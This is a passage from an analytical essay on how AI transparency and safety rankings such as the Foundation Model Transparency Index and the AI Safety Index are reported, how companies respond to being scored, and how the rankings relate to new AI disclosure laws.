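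Averages also encourage writers to treat the companies in an index as the whole industry. If the ten companies that ended up without an FMTI score in 2025 had unusually good or bad disclosure, the average for major developers would differ from the published one.

### Is the attention worth the misunderstandings?

Simple scores attract coverage. FLI lists eleven outlets that featured its December 2025 edition, including the New York Times, Nature and Reuters, and six for its first edition a year earlier. These lists are publicity, and they don't distinguish full articles from passing mentions. The 2025 list also includes the Independent and Fortune, whose stories had misleading headlines. Still, journalists at large news organisations noticed the index, and few of them would have written about 37 indicators without an overall grade.

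Attention to the grades can also lead readers to better questions. After reporting them, eWeek advises companies that buy AI to ask suppliers for current test results, independent testing, plans for handling incidents and reasons for any change to their safety commitments. This advice is more useful to a buyer than knowing that OpenAI got a C, though the grade gave eWeek an occasion to write it.

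The main danger is that readers mistake disclosure for safety, which IBM's publicity encourages. A low score can also lead readers to treat nondisclosure as evidence of poor safety. Stanford HAI writes that xAI and Midjourney share no information about their models' risks or the steps they take to reduce them. A reader could conclude that the companies take no such steps, but the FMTI can't show this.

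Simple scores are probably still worth publishing, because most readers would otherwise hear nothing about the subject. The publishers could prevent many of the mistakes themselves. Journalists were not the first to give a false impression with a C− or to report the FMTI's falling average without its new criteria. Publishers could easily add a line beside IBM's 95 stating that the score measures disclosure, not safety, and anyone who removed it would have to do so deliberately.

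News coverage shows what people could read, but not what they came to believe. Wan and colleagues write that their index has the potential to "shape public opinion" and give this as a reason for disclosing their conflicts of interest, but they do not measure whether it has done so. Some of the articles reveal how their writers understood the scores, and a few writers misunderstood them. But journalists and bloggers have an incentive to choose striking words, so other readers may not make the same mistakes.

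Surveys of trust in AI companies could not show on their own whether the indices affect that trust. If trust in xAI fell after July 2026, the cause might be its F grade, the reports about sexual images from its chatbot, or a general change in attitudes to AI. Most respondents would not have heard of either index, so any effect would be hard to detect.

An experiment would be more informative. Researchers could show one group IBM's score of 95 as the company advertises it, a second group the same score with a sentence explaining that it measures only disclosure, and a third group no score. All three would then rate how safe they think IBM's models are. If the first group gave higher ratings than the third, people would be taking disclosure for safety. The second group's ratings would show whether one sentence is enough to correct the mistake. The same design could test whether people judge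 OpenAI differently depending on whether they see a C, a score of 2.28 or second place out of nine.

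## Whether being ranked changes what companies disclose

The makers of these indices hope to change companies as well as measure them. The best direct evidence that they succeed comes from the FMTI's 2024 edition, during which companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. The eight companies also scored in 2023 gained an average of 19 points. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the index "likely contributes" to such improvements.

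Much of the new information was specific. Six companies said more about how much computing they had used, four about energy and two about carbon emissions. Writer disclosed that it had trained its model on 1,024 Nvidia chips for 74 days. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, disclosed that the people who label its data are all its own employees in Germany, protected by German labour law. Aleph Alpha and Stability AI also made significant changes to their model cards.

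It is hard to believe that all 14 companies would have published this information within the same few months without the team's questionnaire, though they might have published some of it anyway. The index therefore changed what was public, at least for a while, but it is much less clear that it made the companies more open in general.

### What would have happened without the index

Companies also faced growing pressure from other sources at the same time. European negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, the same month the FMTI team began contacting companies for its second edition. Several of the largest developers had recently promised the White House that they would report publicly on their models. Some developers told the team that they were taking part because customers had asked about the transparency of their products, so the index gave them a place to respond to pressure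 that came from customers.

Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty with the White House commitments. They could see what companies had documented, but not what the companies would have done without the commitments. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after a commitment, explaining what they changed because of it. The FMTI team could add a similar question to its form.

One way to estimate an index's effect is to compare companies it has already ranked with companies it has not, and the 2024 edition allows a rough comparison. Six of the 14 companies had never been scored before, and they averaged 57.5 points, about one point less than the eight returning companies. Without the lowest scorer in each group, the newcomers' average is about two points higher. An earlier public ranking therefore made no visible difference to how much a company disclosed once the team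 asked.

The comparison is weak, because all 14 companies had volunteered and the newcomers had been able to read the list of indicators since October 2023. Still, it suggests that the questionnaire affected what companies disclosed more than any embarrassment over an earlier score did.

The 2025 results also suggest that the effect was short-lived. The scores of all six companies included in every edition rose in 2024 and fell in 2025. Harder questions explain part of the fall, but several companies withheld information about their new models that they had disclosed for older ones, and only half as many companies wrote reports as in 2024. If the ranking put lasting pressure on companies, figures such as energy use should have been among the last to disappear, because a company that has published them once has shown that it can calculate them and withstand the publicity.

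IBM and Writer are the exceptions, since both rose sharply in the second edition that included them. But IBM was already fairly open before anyone ranked it. Stanford CRFM's record of IBM's 2024 answers lists the size of its training data as already public.

### Rankings with better evidence

Researchers have studied the effects of some other rankings more closely. Lauren Kogen (2022) examined the 2018 edition of the Ranking Digital Rights index, which covered 26 companies. She read the organisation's internal documents and interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. According to Bommasani and colleagues, she concluded that the index had clear influence and that indices can be useful to social movements.

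Nobody has published a comparable study of the FMTI or the AI Safety Index. Company staff may exaggerate in interviews how seriously they take a ranking, and those who agree to talk are probably the most engaged. But researchers can learn from interviews, and not from scores, who raised the index in a meeting and what happened next. Kogen's case also involved campaigners who could use the results. Critics writing for EleutherAI complained in 2023 that the Stanford centre behind the FMTI had, as far as they knew, never worked with any grassroots campaign, although the centre had warned in its own paper that companies often don't change without public pressure.

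The clearest case of public criticism changing AI products comes from face analysis. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published tests showing that systems from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the three companies' systems about a year later and added systems from Amazon and Kairos. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points at the three companies named in 2018, but it was 31% for Amazon's system and 22.5% for Kairos's.

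This is much better evidence than the FMTI has, because the two new companies show roughly what happened in the same market without the publicity. It is still not an experiment, since the researchers did not choose the companies at random. The result may not carry over to disclosure either. A face-analysis company can fix its errors without revealing anything, and a more accurate product is easier to sell, while a developer that publishes its training data may help its competitors or invite a lawsuit. Outsiders could also retest the face-analysis systems without the companies' cooperation, but much of an FMTI score depends on what a company agrees to disclose.

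Environmental ratings are a closer match. *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) studied several hundred firms after a rating agency for socially minded investors extended its coverage. Firms that got poor ratings later improved their environmental performance more than other firms. The effect was strongest where improvements were cheap and in heavily regulated industries, where a bad reputation is more likely to attract regulators' attention.

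The FMTI's first two editions fit this pattern fairly well. AI21 Labs and Amazon, with 25 and 12 points in 2023, gained 50 and 29 points the next year, while Meta and OpenAI, which had started near the top, gained 6 and 1. Low scorers had more room to improve, though, and many of the gains took little effort. The pattern disappeared in 2025. Of the nine companies that returned that year, the three with the lowest 2024 scores, Amazon, Google and OpenAI, all scored lower than before, perhaps because they had already earned the easy points.

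Rankings can also change organisations in unintended ways. *Rankings and Reactivity* (Espeland and Sauder, 2007) describes how American law schools adapted to the annual *U.S. News & World Report* ranking. Schools moved money into scholarships for applicants with high test scores and sent glossy brochures to the academics who filled in the magazine's reputation survey. Some admitted weaker applicants to part-time programmes, whose students the ranking did not count, or gave their unemployed graduates temporary jobs to raise the employment rate.

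Law schools did this because applicants, employers and donors paid attention to the ranking, so a school that fell a few places could lose students and money. AI developers have much less reason to care about their scores. There is no sign that people choose a chatbot by its FMTI score, and OpenAI lost 14 points in 2025 while remaining one of the most valuable private companies in the world. Because a low score has weak consequences, developers should game the index less, but they should also improve less.

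### Whether companies write for the score

The four critics on EleutherAI's blog called the index "pay-to-win" and expected companies to game it extensively. They predicted that companies would hire staff to write documents about every item on the list, whether or not the documents were informative. They thought large companies would benefit most because they already had the staff. They cited Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it.

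IBM's score of 95 points makes it the obvious company on which to test this prediction. Its answers closely follow the format of the sample answers, and sometimes their wording. On water, both the sample answer and IBM's begin "Our model yielded an estimate of". IBM's report, which Stanford CRFM publishes in full, also contains clues to how the company assembled it. One answer includes what looks like a leftover note from a colleague, beginning "Add that our detailed Web data processing recipes are made public". Two links to IBM's terms carry a tag that ChatGPT attaches to web addresses, so somebody probably used the chatbot to find the page.

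IBM was clearly writing for the form, but many of its answers have real content. For example, it disclosed that it used 832,102 hours of chip time to train its Granite 3.0 model with 8 billion parameters. From that figure it calculated the energy, carbon and water involved:

832,102 hours × 0.7 kW × 1.3 ≈ 757,000 kWh

757,000 kWh × 0.39 kg ≈ 295 tonnes of carbon dioxide

757,000 kWh × 2.83 litres ≈ 2.1 million litres of water

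The 1.3 in the first line covers cooling and other overheads. The three environmental points therefore depend largely on one disclosure about chip time. The power and carbon factors are standard values. IBM measured the water factor at its own data centre in April 2025, whereas the sample answer used a national average.

IBM and Writer are also the only companies that disclosed what their models cost to build. IBM spent $10 million, with $4 million going to data processing and $2 million each to the search for good settings, the final training run, and later training and experiments. Writer reported $7 million to $8 million, including about $6 million for computing and $1.5 million for research and development. Such figures help show whether building a model pays off, and outsiders would struggle to estimate them.

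The two totals may not be comparable, however. IBM multiplied chip-hours by an assumed market price of $2.25 an hour, so its figure appears to leave out salaries and data licence fees, both of which the sample answer included. IBM still got the point because the indicator requires a figure and a method but does not specify which expenses to include.

Some of IBM's other points reflect less public information than the indicators' names suggest. IBM satisfied the indicator on outside access to training data because an auditing firm, Schellman, had access while certifying the company's management of AI, but the public and independent researchers have none. The FMTI team also lists Granite 3.3 as IBM's flagship, while the figures for computing, energy and water are for Granite 3.0.

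When companies publish figures, readers can check them for inconsistencies. IBM reports that it trained the model on 768 chips over 120 days, but running without a break, those chips would reach the 832,102 chip-hours it reported in about 45 days. The longer period may include pauses or other work. Writer's figures from 2024 list 1,024 chips and 74 days, which would allow about 1.8 million chip-hours, twice the 910,000 it reported. Neither gap proves that a company misled anyone.

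IBM has also released material that other developers can use. According to IBM Research, the company gave the Linux Foundation its software for preparing training data and the recipe for a 10-trillion-token dataset. These releases go well beyond documentation, but there is no evidence that IBM made them because of the index.

The critics were wrong about who would benefit, at least among the companies in the index. Wan and colleagues report that established technology firms outscored start-ups by about 46 points to 36, but they appear to have counted Writer as an established firm, despite listing it as a start-up. With Writer counted as a start-up, the averages are 41 for established firms and 40 for start-ups. Google, Amazon and Meta, which can easily afford to hire people to write disclosures, scored 41, 39 and 31. The far smaller AI21 Labs and Writer scored 66 and 72. The critics' fear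 for independent researchers is harder to test, because the team no longer scores projects like theirs.

A company needs both staff to write the answers and the willingness to give them. Chatbots have probably reduced the advantage of a large staff since 2023, and they make it easier for any company to produce a long document with little information. As a safeguard, most of the index's indicators now require a figure, a name or a list.

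### Why companies say nothing

Companies increasingly give reasons for not answering. Anthropic used the same sentence for 27 indicators in 2025, saying the information was proprietary and that it wanted to protect its competitive advantage and intellectual property. Google gave more specific reasons. It said that figures that look harmless separately could together reveal its methods, that there is no standard way to report environmental effects, and that the cost of building its models is highly confidential.

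IBM's arithmetic shows that a developer that knows its chip-hours can estimate its energy use and carbon emissions with three multiplications, so the lack of a standard is a poor excuse for giving no figure at all. But a competitor that knew how much energy Google used could reverse the calculation to estimate Google's chip-hours, and from those the scale of its training run. Google's concern about combining figures is therefore reasonable, even for an indicator that seems to be about the environment.

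Secrecy is also more valuable to some companies than to others. IBM's 8-billion-parameter model is small, and competitors are unlikely to overtake IBM by learning how long it took to train. OpenAI or Google could lose much more by describing its best model. IBM's disclosures are therefore good evidence of what a company can calculate and publish, but weaker evidence of what a leading developer could publish without helping its competitors.

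Security is a weaker reason for withholding information than it first appears. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect their model weights from theft, although companies often argue that describing their defences would help attackers. The eight included Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues think the level of detail they ask for carries little or no risk, and the two companies' answers support that view.

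Lawsuits probably explain much of companies' silence about training data. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case, and a developer that lists its sources may give future claimants evidence. Companies' share of the points for access to training data had already fallen from 20% to 7% in 2024, when almost everything else improved. Bommasani and colleagues attribute the drop to the risk that the data contains copyrighted, private or illegal material. Aleph Alpha gave a different legal reason, saying that German copyright law required it to delete the data after use.

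The same mix of incentives affects what companies publish about testing. The table shows how many of the 13 companies earned each point in 2025.

| Subject | Described it | Published test results | Let outsiders repeat the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | 7 | 12 | 2 |
| Risks | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Measures against those risks | 8 | 3 | 0 |

Good capability results help sell a model, but results on risks may help a customer who sues, so most companies only list the risks they considered. The index gives equal credit for each point, even though the disclosures needed to earn some points could hurt a company more than others.

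Companies also leave questions unanswered for more mundane reasons. A large developer may need lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives to agree before it publishes an answer. In 2024, some companies misunderstood the question, and others did not have the information because only their customers could collect it. Some also told the FMTI team that they share much more with customers than they can with the public. Those companies may score low even on information they give their customers.

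#### Why large companies finish in the middle

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models. In 2025 all five ranked between fourth and ninth, with scores from 31 to 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. They did not look for a hidden agreement, and they know of no evidence that the forum coordinates its members' answers.

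The explanation is plausible, but the scores would probably look similar if these companies ignored the ranking. Their large legal and policy departments write rules for users and privacy policies whether or not an index gives points for them. The companies also guard the details of how they build their models. A company like that will do fairly well on downstream indicators and badly on upstream ones, so its overall score will be in the middle.

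Meta's record doesn't suggest much concern about rank. It fell from first place in 2023 to ninth in 2025, although it wrote its own report and could have disclosed more. In its announcement, Stanford HAI instead favours the explanation that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it. The wide gap between IBM and Meta supports this, since both are large American companies that released the weights of their flagship models.

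### Pause pledges under the AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index is a harder test of whether ranking changes what companies do, because it grades practices that could cost them far more than disclosure. The results are discouraging, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped their promises to pause development while the Future of Life Institute was grading them.

Grades did little to discourage Anthropic from changing its pledge. Its overall score barely changed between July 2025 and July 2026, so any penalty was either too small to see or cancelled by improvements elsewhere. Even losing a full grade would have harmed the company far less than stopping work on a major model while competitors continued.

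In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All three made this conditional on other leading companies, including those in the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms that outsiders could verify. A ranking can embarrass a company for moving later than another, but it cannot meet that condition because it doesn't assure a company of what its competitors will do.

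The index may still have an effect despite these events, since the companies might have retreated further without it. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth over the same period and published a more detailed safety framework. But the institute itself links the fuller frameworks at Meta and four other companies to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe.

### Influence on law

An index could also affect companies indirectly, by giving lawmakers a list of things to require. Wan and colleagues write, without citing a source, that the first FMTI "was incorporated into" the transparency rules of the EU's AI Act and into the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill in the US Congress. In the introduction to the 2024 paper, much of the same team had mentioned both as examples of governments acting on transparency, but had not claimed credit for them.

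The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) cannot have been the source of the EU's requirement that developers summarise their training data. The European Parliament's draft of June 2023 already required a summary of copyrighted training data, four months before the first index appeared. The final Act went further by requiring the summary to cover all the content used in training and follow an official template. This is close to what the FMTI team had recommended, but copyright holders were also lobbying for more detail. The index may have helped with the wording or strengthened the case for these changes, but nothing published so far shows how much.

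Individual researchers have had a more visible role. Bommasani, for example, helped write the EU's Code of Practice. The team, in turn, matched some of its 2025 indicators to the EU's template.

The American bill appeared in December 2023, two months after the index and with a very similar name. The timing makes some influence plausible. The bill would have required the Federal Trade Commission to set disclosure standards for developers, including on training data, but Congress did not pass it in that session, so it put no new duty on any company.

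Several US states have passed laws that require AI developers to disclose information. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and that New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect at the start of 2027. These laws mostly deal with catastrophic risk, so they have more in common with the AI Safety Index than with the FMTI.

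| Subject | What the indices look for | What the laws require |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the training data | FMTI: a figure for each type of data | EU: a broad range for each type |
| Companies that license data to the developer | FMTI: the five largest, by name | EU: whether it has such licences |
| Websites copied for training | FMTI: the name of the crawler and how sites can refuse it | EU: the domain names that supplied the most content |
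| Energy used in training | FMTI: a public estimate, or an explanation of what the developer doesn't know | EU: an estimate in documents for the regulator |
| Plan for controlling extreme risks | AI Safety Index: a grade for its quality | California and New York: publication |
| Serious incidents | AI Safety Index: reporting and response | Reports to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York |

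The laws don't require developers to publish most of the information covered by the FMTI's upstream indicators. None requires them to disclose what a model cost, how much computing it used or what they paid the people who labelled its data. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the AI Act requires little public disclosure from developers, because much of the information goes to regulators and business customers. The EU summary does, however, cover which websites supplied the most text, which no FMTI indicator does.

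The main advantage of a law over an index is that a company cannot decline to take part. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, and California forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. Index makers have never been able to inspect a company this way.

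There are early signs that companies respond to legal pressure. Google added harmful manipulation, a risk also named in the EU's Code of Practice, to its safety framework. This is only one example, and Google signed the Code voluntarily, but it is more specific evidence than any linking a company's policy change to its rank in an index.

The new laws will make the effect of rankings harder to isolate, because a company that discloses more in 2027 may be doing so to comply. Comparing large and small developers can help, since New York's disclosure duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and AI21 Labs and Writer are probably below that threshold. If large developers publish much more about their safety plans and incidents while the small ones do not, the law is the most likely cause. If the small ones improve just as much, pressure from customers or from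 the index is a better explanation.
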